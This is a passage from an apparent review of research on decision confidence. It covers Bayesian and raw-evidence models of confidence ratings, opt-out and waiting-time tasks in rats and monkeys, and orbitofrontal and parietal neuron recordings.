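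Adler and Ma also found that the 0.75 prediction requires a range of stimuli much wider than the noise. If every stimulus lies close to the boundary, no reading gives much information about the answer, and a good observer will never be very confident. Rausch and Zehetleitner showed that the number of difficulty levels matters as well. If an experiment uses only strengths 0 and 1, equally often, applying Bayes' theorem to each reading gives a mean confidence of about 0.64 for the neutral stimuli. If the strengths are 0 and 10, a reading near the boundary almost certainly came from a neutral stimulus, and confidence drops to 0.5. Experiments often use a handful of fixed levels, as the odour task did with its seven mixtures, so the 0.75 prediction is the least likely of the four to hold across experiments.

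Their main objection concerns what the observer knows about difficulty. A driver in heavy rain who has to tell whether a traffic light is red or green has an impression of the colour, but also sees the rain. A good estimate of confidence should use both. Rausch and Zehetleitner therefore gave their simulated observer two readings, $e$ for the answer and $r$ for the strength of the stimulus. With $k$ standing for the possible strengths and the two answers equally likely, the probability that the answer is A becomes

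$$P(A \mid e,r)=\frac{\sum_k P(k)\,P(r\mid k)\,P(e\mid k,A)}{\sum_k P(k)\,P(r\mid k)\,\bigl[P(e\mid k,A)+P(e\mid k,B)\bigr]}$$

The observer considers every possible strength and gives more weight to those that fit the reading $r$. If $r$ is pure noise, this reduces to the standard model. If $r$ is precise, the observer in effect knows how strong each stimulus is, and the results change:

| Stimulus strength | Strength unknown: correct | Strength unknown: errors | Strength known: correct | Strength known: errors |
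|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

Both observers make the same choices from the same readings. But an observer who knows that a stimulus is strong can treat even a reading slightly to one side as good evidence, so it remains fairly confident on the rare occasions when it is wrong. Its confidence rises with strength on both correct choices and errors, which Rausch and Zehetleitner call the double-increase pattern. In the simulations, confidence that used a precise reading of strength predicted accuracy better than confidence that ignored it, and even a very noisy reading of strength never made the predictions worse. The pattern is therefore not a reliable sign of a crude shortcut, although some researchers had treated it as one. When the reading of strength was moderately precise, confidence on errors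 hardly changed with strength.

Hangya and colleagues partly anticipated this. They wrote that the fall in confidence on errors applies only if the observer cannot learn how hard each trial is, and recommended mixing the difficulties in random order. Random order stops people from inferring difficulty from earlier trials, but they can still see that a picture is faint or vanished quickly.

The human evidence is mixed, as we would expect from this account. Rausch and Zehetleitner list the click task, the country task and a visual task with black and white squares as showing the folded X, along with the rats' waiting times. They also list six human studies that do not fit the pattern. In three, confidence on errors rose with stimulus strength, in two it was roughly flat, and in one it rose for some people and fell for others. The three with a clear rise all varied difficulty through a separate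 feature, such as the share of dots moving together or the time before a second image masked the first. In the tasks that showed the folded X, difficulty came from the balance of evidence, so it is hard to perceive the difficulty separately from the answer.

Timing is another possible explanation. In the experiment where a single eye movement gave both the choice and the confidence, confidence on errors fell with strength in some people and rose in others. Sanders and colleagues suspect that those people were still receiving evidence while they formed their reports. Desender, Boldt and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions*, provide some evidence that timing matters. Twenty-eight people judged the direction of moving dots and rated their confidence a second after answering. The share of dots moving together set the difficulty. The folded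 X appeared, even though people may have been able to see the difficulty as a separate feature. But timing cannot explain every case either, because in the task with masked images, confidence on errors rose with strength whether people gave their ratings with the choice or after it.

The delay in the dot experiment also gave people time to process more evidence after answering. When they rated themselves "certainly wrong", they were right only 23% of the time. The single-reading model rules this out, so they must have used that later evidence. Such evidence can produce the falling line on errors by itself, because a strong stimulus exposes a mistake more quickly than a weak one. Desender and colleagues found much the same pattern whether the dots kept moving during the one-second delay or the screen went blank, but people can keep processing what they saw after the screen goes blank.

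These objections mean that researchers cannot expect the same pattern in every task, but they do not affect the definition of confidence or the method of deriving predictions from it. A missing folded X does not show that an animal lacks confidence, and researchers who search for neurons with that pattern may miss neurons that represent confidence correctly. Rausch and Zehetleitner recommend measuring the pattern in behaviour separately for each task, and fitting competing models to the data instead of relying on a signature alone.

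### Probability or raw evidence

The patterns also do not prove that anyone computed a probability. The mean distances in the first table form a folded X, and they involve no probabilities. Similarly, Hangya and colleagues simulated millions of statistical tests, each comparing two samples of 20 measurements to decide which came from the population with the higher mean. They measured confidence as 1 minus the p-value, where the p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the populations were the same. This measure rose with the true difference when the test picked the right population and fell when it picked the wrong one. They presented this as a sign that the patterns are general, but it also means that we cannot tell from the patterns which calculation produced them.

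Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, set out to separate the two possibilities. Their method is to vary the difficulty, tell people how hard each trial is, and see how much evidence people need before they move up from one confidence rating to the next. When strength is known and both answers are equally likely, the log odds of being right are

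$$\log\frac{C}{1-C} = 2 \times \text{stimulus strength} \times \text{distance from the boundary}$$

A person who rates probability should therefore demand less evidence on easy trials. Someone who rates the raw evidence should use the same cut-off on every trial:

| Condition | Stimulus strength | Distance needed for a confidence of 0.73 | Confidence at a distance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.62 |
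| Medium | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Easy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |

In each of three experiments, 20 people judged whether a faint striped patch tilted left or right and rated their confidence from 50 to 100. The patches had three levels of difficulty, set by their contrast. In the first experiment, which used data from an earlier study, the level changed at random and participants didn't know which was coming. In the second, a cue before every trial showed the difficulty, and participants had practised with feedback at each level. In the third, the difficulty stayed the same for 120 trials in a row, with feedback after every answer. The scoring rewarded people for reporting their true probability of being right, so they had a reason to use what they knew about difficulty.

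Xue and colleagues measured how far each cut-off moved between the hard and easy conditions, by dividing the difference between its two values by their sum. For a person who rates probability, the cut-offs should move when measured as evidence and stay still when measured as log odds. For a person who rates raw evidence, the reverse should happen. In the example above, the measure that moves would score 0.6 and the other would score 0. The observed scores were:

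| Experiment | Movement measured as evidence | Movement measured as log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty not announced | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Difficulty announced before each trial | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Same difficulty for 120 trials | 0.19 | 0.51 |

People adjusted their cut-offs in the right direction, but by much less than the probability account requires. Xue and colleagues also fitted eight pairs of models, which differed in their assumptions about lapses of attention, noise in the ratings and bias between left and right. The raw-evidence model fitted better in all eight pairs and all three experiments.

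The first experiment alone is little evidence against the claim that people calculate their probability of being right from everything they know about the task, because an observer who does not know the difficulty should use fixed cut-offs anyway. The second and third are strong evidence against that claim, but weaker evidence that no probability is involved. An observer would also have a fixed mapping from evidence to confidence if it learned how often it is right at each distance, averaged over all difficulties, and then ignored the cue. Xue and colleagues think it unlikely that people ignored such a prominent cue, but concede that they cannot tell from their results which part of the probability account fails. They also accept that ratings based on raw evidence can still stand in for the probability of being right.

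Such an observer produces the folded X, a pattern whose proof assumes that a given reading always leads to the same confidence. People who made full use of the cue would have moved towards the double-increase pattern. Their failure to do so counts against a full calculation of probability, and it also helps to explain why people show the folded X.

Practice moved people closer to the probability account. Between the first and second halves of the third experiment, the score for movement measured as evidence rose from 0.24 to 0.47, and the score for log odds fell from 0.77 to 0.52. By the end, the participants were about midway between the two accounts. It is unclear whether longer training would complete the change, because the experiment lasted only 720 trials, whereas the listeners in the click task averaged more than 4,000 each. Xue and colleagues assumed that higher contrast strengthens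 the evidence and leaves the noise unchanged, so their data cannot test a compromise in which people divide the evidence by their estimate of the noise before rating it.

Experiments that change confidence without changing accuracy also challenge the probability account. Suppose a person sees a 4 and a 6 printed over each other and has to say which is darker. Darkening both digits can make people more confident without changing their accuracy. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* (Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues, 2021) explains such results with a network in which one set of units compares the two options and makes the choice, while another set adds up the evidence for each option separately. Confidence depends mainly on the total for the chosen option and little on the evidence against it. This network reproduced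 people's accuracy, response times and confidence ratings better than one that took both choice and confidence from the comparing units.

Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, defend the view that confidence is an estimate of the probability of being right. They trained neural networks to classify images and to predict the probability that their own answers were correct. The networks were not trained to be biased, but like people, they became more confident when both overlapping images were strengthened. The bias came from the training images, which varied in contrast. In such images, the evidence for the true category varies more than twice as much as the evidence for its rival, and an ideal observer that has learned this shows the same bias. People's bias in the laboratory may therefore come from a sound way of estimating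 probability, learned from ordinary images and applied to unusual ones, rather than from a shortcut. A similar argument might explain the fixed cut-offs, since people seldom know in advance how hard an everyday judgement will be, but the networks were not tested for this.

Tasks with more than two possible answers offer another way to tell the accounts apart. With three options, a person can have equally strong evidence for the chosen answer on two trials, but nearly as much evidence for another answer on only one of them. The person is less likely to be right on that trial. In *Probability versus Evidence*, Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev compare the two families of models on such tasks. They name the field's reliance on two-choice tasks as a main reason the question has stayed open.

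## How confidence is turned into waiting, leaving or declining

Knowing the probability of being right does not settle what to do. A student who is 70% sure of an answer should write it down in an exam that ignores mistakes, but perhaps leave a blank in one that deducts marks for them. Let $R$ be the gain from a right answer, $L$ the loss from a wrong one and $A$ the gain from declining. A student who answers with confidence $C$ can expect $CR-(1-C)L$, so answering is better when this exceeds $A$. That happens when

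$$C > \frac{A+L}{R+L}$$

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and a blank scores 0, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.75. At a confidence of 0.8, answering gains 0.2 points on average, and at 0.7 it loses 0.2. The same calculation gives the confidence above which a language model should answer rather than abstain.

In a choice between two options, the favoured one always has a probability of at least 0.5. Declining is therefore worthwhile only if the threshold is above 0.5, which requires $2A + L > R$. The payoffs that *metacognition in the rat* criticises, six pellets for a right answer and three for declining, narrowly failed to meet this condition. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* describes an artificial network that learned a monkey's version of the task. The sure reward for declining was 0.7 times the full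 one, which puts the threshold at 0.7 when mistakes carry no penalty.

The formula assumes that people dislike losing a point as much as they like gaining one, which is often untrue. Sanders describes an experiment with a patient who had blindsight, the ability to respond correctly to things in a part of the visual field where brain damage has removed conscious sight. The patient judged whether a pattern had appeared, then staked either 50p or £1 on being right. In the blind half, 70% of the judgements were correct, yet the patient chose the higher stake on only 67 of 141 correct trials, compared with 24 of 25 in the healthy half.

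The patient's low bets may reflect a dislike of losses, even if the patient knew which judgements were good. At confidence $C$, a bet of $S$ pounds at even odds gains $S(2C-1)$ on average, so the higher stake is better whenever confidence is above 0.5. But someone who feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain should bet high only above 0.67, and someone who feels it three times as strongly only above 0.75. At 70% accuracy, two people with equal confidence could therefore easily bet differently. Sanders cites later work that found this dislike of losses in people doing the same task.

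### From restarting to waiting

In Kepecs and his colleagues' 2008 experiment, rats could show their confidence by how long they waited for a reward. After the rats had learned to sort odours for a delayed reward, the team made the delay much longer and let them leave and start a new trial before finding out whether they had been right. Medical Xpress' *Study shows that laboratory rats calculate confidence to make decisions* (2008) compares the rat to a driver who took a turn on the way to an unfamiliar restaurant and has seen nothing for several minutes. A driver who followed a hunch should turn back sooner than one with printed directions.

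The rats mostly abandoned the uncertain trials. Sanders adds that restarts also showed the error half of the folded X, because after a mistake, the rats were more likely to restart if the mixture had been easy. A rat that had only learned which mixtures were hard would have stayed after every easy mixture, including those it got wrong.

A restart is a yes-or-no response, so a rat that nearly left and a rat that was almost certain both count as having stayed. Lak and colleagues therefore measured how long each rat was willing to wait. The rat had to keep its snout in the chosen port while it waited for water, and infrared beams detected when it left. On most correct trials, the water arrived before the rat gave up, which showed only that the rat would have waited at least that long. To measure full waiting times after correct choices, the researchers withheld the water on 10% to 15% of correct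 trials, never twice in a row. Ten rats, each trained for about six to eight weeks, completed about 47,500 trials without any drug.

The researchers drew the delays from an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones rare. If water is coming at all, it is equally likely to arrive in the next moment however long the rat has already waited. If they had spread the delays evenly, that chance would have risen towards the end, giving even a doubtful rat a reason to keep waiting. With exponential delays, only the rat's belief that water is coming should change during the wait.

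### How long an ideal rat should wait

Suppose a rat arrives at the port with confidence $C$. If it chose correctly, the probability that the water has still not come after $t$ seconds is $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the typical delay and was 1.5 seconds in this experiment. If it chose wrongly, no water will come, so that probability is 1. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the choice was right, given that no water has come yet, is

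$$C_t = \frac{C\,e^{-t/\tau}}{C\,e^{-t/\tau} + 1 - C}$$

While it stays, the rat can expect $C_t/\tau$ drops of water per second. If it leaves, it can earn its usual rate from new trials, which Lak and colleagues call the opportunity cost, $k$. It should leave when the first rate falls to the level of the second, which happens when $C_t = k\tau$. Solving for the time gives their formula for the optimal wait:

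$$WT = \tau \,\ln\!\left[\frac{C}{1-C}\times\frac{1-k\tau}{k\tau}\right]$$

This is again a threshold rule, but one that the rat applies continuously while its confidence falls. If $k\tau$ is 0.2, which means that the rat earns a drop every 7.5 seconds on average, it should leave once the probability that it chose correctly has dropped to 0.2:

| Time without water | Initial confidence 0.5 | Initial confidence 0.6 | Initial confidence 0.9 |
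|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 2 seconds | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| 4 seconds | already left | already left | 0.38 |
| Leaves after | 2.1 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

Every 1.5 seconds without water lowers the log odds of having been right by 1, so the optimal wait increases linearly with the log odds of the initial confidence. Raising confidence from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.6 seconds to the wait, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 3.6 seconds. Waiting time is therefore especially good at separating high levels of confidence, which people tend to crowd together at the top of a rating scale.

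A higher opportunity cost shortens every wait by the same amount, so the gap between waits after confident and doubtful choices stays the same. If the rat could earn water twice as fast elsewhere, $k\tau$ would be 0.4, and each wait in the table would be about 1.5 seconds shorter. Lak and colleagues note that a rat should leave immediately if its confidence is below $k\tau$. With two options, confidence is never below 0.5, so this can happen only when new trials yield more than one drop every three seconds.

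The formula leaves out some features of the task. The researchers sometimes withheld the water after a correct choice, so even a rat that was certain of its choice could not be certain of a reward. If they withheld it on one correct trial in eight, the optimal wait would fall from 5.4 seconds to 4.0 at a confidence of 0.9, and from 2.1 seconds to 1.7 at a confidence of 0.5. The water also never came later than eight seconds. A rat that knew this and could time itself perfectly would never wait longer than that, but real rats sometimes waited 15 seconds.

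### How well the model fitted

Lak and colleagues had already estimated the noise, $\sigma$, from the rats' choices, so they only had to fit the opportunity cost, $k$, to the waiting times. With only these two fitted numbers, the model matched the average wait in each condition well. To match the full spread of waits, the researchers also had to allow for animals' imprecise sense of time. They assumed that timing errors grow in proportion to the time elapsed, with a standard deviation of 30%, a figure from earlier research. A rat that means to leave after 5 seconds will often leave a second or two early or late. Errors of this size can explain some of the waits beyond eight seconds.

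The researchers fitted $k$ to the overall distribution of waiting times, without using information about which waits followed correct choices, so the model's difference between correct choices and errors was a real prediction. When the mixture was easier, the rats waited longer after correct choices and less time after errors. Accuracy rose with waiting time from about chance to nearly perfect. In all ten rats, accuracy improved more steeply with easier mixtures on trials with the longest 30% of waits than on the rest. The model's curves closely matched the data from the rat that the paper shows in detail. In the same study, silencing the orbitofrontal cortex weakened the link between waiting and confidence without making the choices less accurate.

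The researchers chose the value of $k$ that best fitted the waits, so the fit does not show that the rats waited for the best length of time overall. To show that, they would have had to calculate $k$ from what each rat was earning and check that the waits agreed with it. They also conclude that only models that include the probability of being correct can explain the waiting times. This is too strong because, as with the human ratings, raw distance from the boundary puts trials in the same order as probability does when noise is constant. A rat could have learned through trial and error how long to wait at each distance.

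Sanders had people do the click task, wait for a delayed reward, and then say how confident they were. How long they waited correlated strongly with the confidence they reported. This is probably the best evidence that the rats' waits measure something like what people mean by confidence. Rats doing a version of the click task gave up more readily than people did, but their waits showed the same patterns.

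Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, used a similar wager with monkeys, which had to keep a hand on a touchscreen until the reward came. When two monkeys judged which picture was sharper under sham brain stimulation, each extra second of waiting was associated with 16% higher odds of being right in one monkey and 19% higher odds in the other. In a comparison of perception and memory, waiting times across all four monkeys did not correlate with how quickly they had answered, so they were unlikely to be using their speed as a cue to how well they had done.

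### What else affects waiting time

Sanders lists three things that affect how an animal's confidence translates into waiting time: what it knows about the delays, how much it values its time, and how accurately it can measure time. Each can change how long the animal waits even if its confidence stays the same.

An animal's waiting time reflects how strongly it expects a reward, whatever that expectation is based on, and it can expect a reward without having made a difficult judgement. In *Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans*, both species waited longer after choosing the option that they had learned by experience paid off more often. *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* reports that rats stayed longer at a reward spout when the reward was more probable. Lak and colleagues could interpret waiting time as a measure of confidence because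 they kept the size of the reward and the distribution of delays the same on every trial.

When the size of the reward does vary, rats do not clearly follow the optimal rule. Costa (2014), in *Neural and behavioral correlates of decision confidence*, offered rats more water on one side for blocks of trials. If the reward doubles and $k\tau$ stays at 0.2, the rat should wait until the probability of having been right falls to 0.1, which adds 1.2 seconds to every wait. The rats chose the richer side more often, but they waited equally long on both sides. The larger reward may have lengthened their waits while lower confidence shortened them, because a rat that favours one side will go there on weaker evidence. Costa explained the results with a model that combines two estimates of confidence, only one of which the reward biases.

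An animal can also wait less because it is impatient rather than unsure. Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues (2019), in *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, trained rats to report whether a striped patch hidden in visual noise was horizontal or vertical. Silencing the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning about rewards, shortened the rats' waits by 4.6 seconds on average but did not make them less accurate. Waits shortened by about the same amount for clear and unclear patches, as one would expect if the rats had become less patient rather than less confident. Because either change can lower the average wait, researchers need to look at how waits vary with the evidence to tell them apart.

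The same rats did not show the folded X. They waited 4.7 seconds longer after correct choices than after errors, but clearer patches lengthened the wait after both. This double-increase pattern makes sense for an animal that can see how noisy the patch is. The rats might also have partly learned to wait longer after clear patches because those led to rewards more often. That cannot be the full explanation, since it would not make them wait longer after correct choices.

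Recent experience had a smaller effect in the odour task. Seven of Lak and colleagues' ten rats waited longer if they had been correct on the previous trial, and five waited longer if their previous wait had been long. Both effects make sense if rats keep updating their estimate of when the water tends to come. These effects shifted waiting times overall without significantly changing how waiting depended on the evidence, but they make the wait on any one trial a less exact measure of confidence.

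Waiting times are also harder to analyse than ratings because the researcher sees the full waiting time on every error but on only a few correct trials. Suppose a rat is right on 80 trials out of 100 and the experimenter withholds the water on 10 of those 80. The researcher then has full waiting times from 10 correct trials and 20 errors, so the rat appears to be right only a third of the time. Each of the 10 correct trials has to count eight times to restore the true proportion. Lak and colleagues made a correction of this kind, matching trials by mixture, before calculating how accuracy varied with waiting time.

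### The case against opt-out tasks

Despite these problems, Kepecs and Mainen consider post-decision wagers with a continuous stake "the best available metrics of confidence". An opt-out trial produces either a choice or a refusal, so the researcher has to infer an animal's confidence from how often it declines each kind of stimulus, and processes other than confidence can produce the same frequencies.

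One such process is ordinary learning. If an animal earns more on average by declining difficult stimuli, it can learn to treat declining as the correct response to them. Sanders describes this as essentially a choice among three categories. In *Uncertainty in pigeons*, Sole, Shettleworth and Bennett (2003) had pigeons classify a display of lit pixels as sparse or dense for six food pellets, or peck an "uncertain" option for a smaller but guaranteed number. Like monkeys and people in similar experiments, the birds chose "uncertain" most often when the display was hard to classify. They could have done this by learning to peck "uncertain" for displays of medium density.

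The psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues tried to prevent such learning by giving rewards only after a block of trials, so that the animal could not easily tell which response had earned which reward. Sanders replies that a more sophisticated learner could still work out how the responses and rewards were connected.

Another approach is to force the animal to answer on some trials. In the rat experiment Crystal (2019) describes, a rat heard a short or long noise, with the boundary at about four seconds. Two openings were then usually lit, one leading to the test and the other skipping it, but on some trials only one was lit. If rats decline when they feel unsure, they should be more accurate on a given noise when they chose the test than when they had to take it. If they simply avoid certain noises, they should be equally accurate either way. According to Sanders, experiments of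 this type have found the difference in monkeys and rats but not in pigeons, which suggests that pigeons' use of the "uncertain" option may not reflect confidence.

*Metacognition in the rat* offers an explanation that even this check does not rule out. A rat may hear noises as short, medium or long and decline the medium ones. Because its hearing is imprecise, it will sometimes hear a short noise as medium and decline a test it would have passed. One rat was right on more than 95% of easy tests when it had to take them, yet declined at least half of them when it could. This is hard to explain as a sensible use of confidence, because the rat gave up three pellets each time it declined.

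Such a rat would also be more accurate on the tests it chose. In the odour example with 10 points of noise, a rat that must always answer is right on 73% of sniffs of the 56:44 mixture. If it declines whenever a mixture smells less than 10 points from the boundary, it is right on 86% of those it accepts. A rat with a confidence threshold of 0.84 would behave identically, because when noise is constant, a reading closer to the boundary always means a lower probability of being right. Better accuracy on accepted tests therefore shows that the animal uses its internal reading of the stimulus, but not whether it has learned a middle category or a probability.

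Foote (2010), who had co-written the rat study, accepted that explanations without metacognition may account for such data and designed a different test. On some trials, a rat could choose between classifying a noise immediately and hearing it again first. An animal that knows it is unsure has a good reason to choose the repeat, because it provides more information instead of a small reward for declining.

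Inattention and low motivation are the other alternatives. If a rat notices that it has not been paying attention, or does not much want the larger reward, it may take the guaranteed one without assessing the evidence. It would then decline more often on trials it would have failed, so its accuracy on the remaining trials would rise.

### The defence of opt-out tasks

The best opt-out tasks let the animal decline only after it has seen the stimulus. In the moving-dot task that Khalvati and colleagues describe, a monkey declines by choosing a safe target, which is offered on only some trials and appears midway through the delay between the dots and the signal to respond. Until then, the monkey cannot know whether it will be able to decline, so it has to prepare an answer on every trial. Researchers who use this design therefore call it post-decision wagering, although they still don't learn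 the monkey's answer when it chooses the safe target.

*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* argues that the behaviour of two monkeys in this task rules out the simpler explanations. The monkeys took the safe reward most often when the motion was weak or brief, which random lapses of attention would not produce. Like the monkeys that Fetsch and colleagues describe, they also answered more accurately when they turned down the safe reward than when it was not offered, which judging difficulty alone cannot explain. But a monkey that judged difficulty and also noticed its own lapses could have shown both patterns.

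Accuracy on the easiest trials can limit how much lapses explain. Since the monkey does not know which difficulty is coming, complete lapses should be equally common on easy and hard trials. If it is right on 98% of the easiest trials and can only guess during a lapse, its attention lapsed on at most 4% of trials. Avoiding every lapse would then raise its accuracy on a hard stimulus only from 73% to 74%. Any larger improvement must have another cause, which could still be a milder loss of attention that lowers accuracy only when the evidence is weak.

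Post-decision wagers do not remove the problem of attention either. Suppose a rat never assesses how strong the evidence is but notices when its attention has lapsed, which happens on 10% of trials. On those trials it guesses and waits 2 seconds. On all others it waits 5 seconds, and is right half the time on the 50:50 mixture and 98% of the time on an easy one. Nearly three quarters of its errors on the easy mixture then come from lapses, compared with a tenth on the 50:50 mixture. As the mixture gets easier, its average wait therefore falls from 4.7 seconds to 2.8 on errors and rises slightly, from 4.7 seconds to 4.8, on correct trials.

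This rat produces a lopsided folded X, because its waits after correct choices hardly change with the difficulty of the mixture. A rat that uses confidence should also wait considerably longer after correct choices when the mixture is easy. The waiting task can distinguish the two rats because it records both a choice and a graded wager, the waiting time, on the same trial. A researcher can therefore compare the sizes of both effects with the model's predictions.

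## Confidence signals in the brain

An animal's waits and refusals show that an internal signal tracks its chance of being right, but not where in the brain that signal is, or whether the brain computes it together with the choice or in a separate step. Researchers have recorded from single neurons to find the signal, and have temporarily silenced parts of the brain to test whether behaviour depends on it.

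### The 2008 recordings

Kepecs, Mainen and their colleagues recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex while rats sorted odour mixtures. Yeung and Summerfield (2012) explain in *Metacognition in human decision-making* that after a rat had chosen, but before it learned the outcome, the neurons fired at different rates for correct choices and errors, even when the difficulty was the same. The difference must have come from inside the rat, since it had not yet received any outside sign of whether its choice was right.

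Many of the neurons fired as confidence models predict, with a signal that depended on both the difficulty of the mixture and whether the choice was right. *Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network* notes that some orbitofrontal neurons fire more as confidence rises and others fire more as it falls. Both kinds carry the same information, with the sign reversed.

The recorded neurons fired at different rates for correct choices and errors, even when the rat had smelled the same mixture. If their firing had reflected only how often each mixture led to water, it would have been the same whether or not the rat then chose correctly. Kepecs and his colleagues also found that the firing could not be explained by recent rewards, which might raise a rat's expectations for the next trial.

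These checks rule out a learned link between reward and the actual mixture, but the rat could still have learned how often each of its own noisy readings of the mixture leads to reward. That is compatible with Kepecs's account, which counts such learning as one way to compute confidence.

The team explained the firing with a race model. The neurons' activity reflected the gap between the total evidence for each of the two options at the moment of choice. This activity continued after the choice, when the rat had to decide whether to stay at the port.

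### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

A neuron's firing can vary with confidence without affecting behaviour, so Lak and colleagues tested how disrupting the orbitofrontal cortex affected rats' waiting. On alternate testing days, they injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, through thin tubes implanted on both sides of the brain. On the other days they injected salt water or nothing.

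The main result comes from four rats. Silencing the region did not measurably change how accurately any of them sorted the odours. The average wait also stayed the same in three of the four, and across the group. But the waits became a worse guide to whether the rat had been right. They got shorter after correct choices and longer after errors, and they depended less on the difficulty of the mixture. A rescaled AUROC, measuring how well waiting time separated correct choices from errors, fell in all four rats.

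These changes rule out some simple explanations. A rat that had lost interest in water would have left earlier after every choice, and a rat that had lost its sense of time would probably have waited for a different length of time on average. The results look more like the noisy reporting that Sanders and colleagues added to their model of human ratings. For example, a rat that is right 75% of the time might wait 5 seconds on average after correct choices and 3 seconds after errors. If half of its waits were replaced with waits from randomly chosen trials, the averages would become 4.75 and 3.75 seconds. The overall average would still be 4.5 seconds, but the difference between correct choices and errors would fall from 2 seconds to 1.

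Four rats is a small sample, although each completed many trials and the main effect appeared in every one. The researchers had implanted tubes in nine rats but left five out of the main analysis because the tubes missed the target. In three of these five, the tubes were too far to the side, and muscimol affected neither accuracy nor waiting. In the other two, some of the tubes reached the piriform cortex, a region that processes smells, and the drug made the rats less accurate. The main result therefore probably does not come from the surgery or from a general effect of the drug. It also seems to depend on a fairly small area, the lower outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex, but groups of two and three rats are too small to establish this firmly.

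Rats need the anterior cingulate cortex, as well as the orbitofrontal cortex, to match their waits to the evidence. Stolyarova and colleagues silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies along the inner surface of the front of the brain, in rats that judged striped patches. The rats were as accurate as before and waited about 3.5 seconds longer on average, but they no longer adjusted their waits to the clarity of the patch.

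### Neurons that carry one variable

Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond to many things besides confidence, including the size of a reward and the probability of a reward that an odour reliably predicts. Researchers who tried to make sense of these responses found no obvious order in them. "What people found was a mess," Kepecs said in Medical Xpress' *Key mystery about how the brain produces cognition is finally understood* (2019).

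This makes it risky to search the region for confidence neurons. Among 500 neurons with no connection to confidence, about 25 would pass a test at the usual 5% significance level by chance. Junya Hirokawa, Kepecs and their colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by grouping neurons before deciding what any of them represented. They trained rats on a task that combined difficult judgements with choices about value, and used an algorithm to group neurons with similar responses. The neurons fell into distinct groups, and when the team compared these with a model of the rats' choices, each group matched one variable in the model. One of these variables was confidence.

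Including value in the task was important because confidence and expected reward are hard to tell apart when every correct choice earns the same drop of water. Expected reward is then the probability of being right multiplied by a constant, so a neuron that tracks one also tracks the other. When the value of a correct choice varies, expected reward can change while confidence stays the same.

It is still unclear how strictly each neuron encodes a single variable. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed their recordings of mice making economic choices, this time without assuming that each neuron encodes only one variable. They reached the same conclusions as before about how the layers of the cortex differ. This supports those conclusions, but it also means that the conclusions cannot be used to test the assumption.

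### One signal for smell, hearing and learning

If neurons represent the probability of being right, they should do so whichever sense supplied the evidence. Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*. Rats made some decisions by smell and others by hearing, then waited for a delayed reward. Single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex represented confidence in the same way for both senses, so they could not have been responding only to the strength of an odour.

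The activity of these neurons predicted two kinds of behaviour: how long the rat waited on the current trial, and how it changed its choice strategy on later ones. The second makes sense if the rat learns from surprises. Let $r$ be 1 when water arrives and 0 when it does not. The difference between the result and what the rat expected is its prediction error:

$$\delta = r - C$$

When a rat with a confidence of 0.95 receives water, the error is only 0.05, so the rat has little reason to change its behavior. At a confidence of 0.6, the error is 0.4, so the same drop of water should affect the rat's later choices more.

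Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal prediction errors. If these errors depend on confidence, the neurons should fire more after a confident choice, because the rat is more likely to get water, but less when the water arrives, because it is less surprising. Cortese (2021), in *Metacognitive resources for adaptive learning*, cites later work by Armin Lak and others on how confidence can change the size of prediction errors. Cortese also reviews evidence that confidence affects how quickly people and animals learn, and adds that confidence can take the place of a prediction error when they get no feedback.

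A project report published by the DFG, Germany's main research funding agency, describes follow-up recordings from a common type of inhibitory neuron in rats. Many of these neurons became active just as the rat gave up waiting, so they may help turn low confidence into a decision to leave. Recordings alone cannot show whether the neurons cause the rat to leave or only respond to the decision.

The case for a fully general confidence signal is weaker outside these experiments. They tested smell and hearing, which are both forms of perception, and Cai and colleagues concluded that monkeys' ability to judge their own decisions differs considerably between perception and memory. A summary of one of Kepecs's grants on the database Grantome includes the hypothesis that the orbitofrontal cortex "generates" an abstract confidence signal. The recordings show that such a signal is present there, but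 it could originate elsewhere.

### The same neurons for choice and confidence

A few months after the rat recordings appeared, *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons* (Kiani and Shadlen, 2009) reported confidence signals in a region that takes part in the choice itself. Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements. Two monkeys did the moving-dot task with a safe target. They could answer by looking at one of two direction targets, or look at the safe target for a guaranteed reward about 80% as large as the reward for a correct answer.

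Each neuron responded to one part of the screen, and the experimenters placed one of the direction targets there. The neuron fired faster as evidence for that target built up and more slowly as evidence for the opposite target built up. When the monkey later chose the safe target, which gave a certain reward, the firing had stayed between these two levels even before the safe target appeared.

An intermediate average firing rate can come from a mixture of high and low rates. If a neuron fired 40 times a second on half of these trials and 10 times on the other half, its average would be 25, and the monkey might have been firmly committed to one direction every time. But Kiani and Shadlen found significantly less variation from trial to trial than such a mixture would produce.

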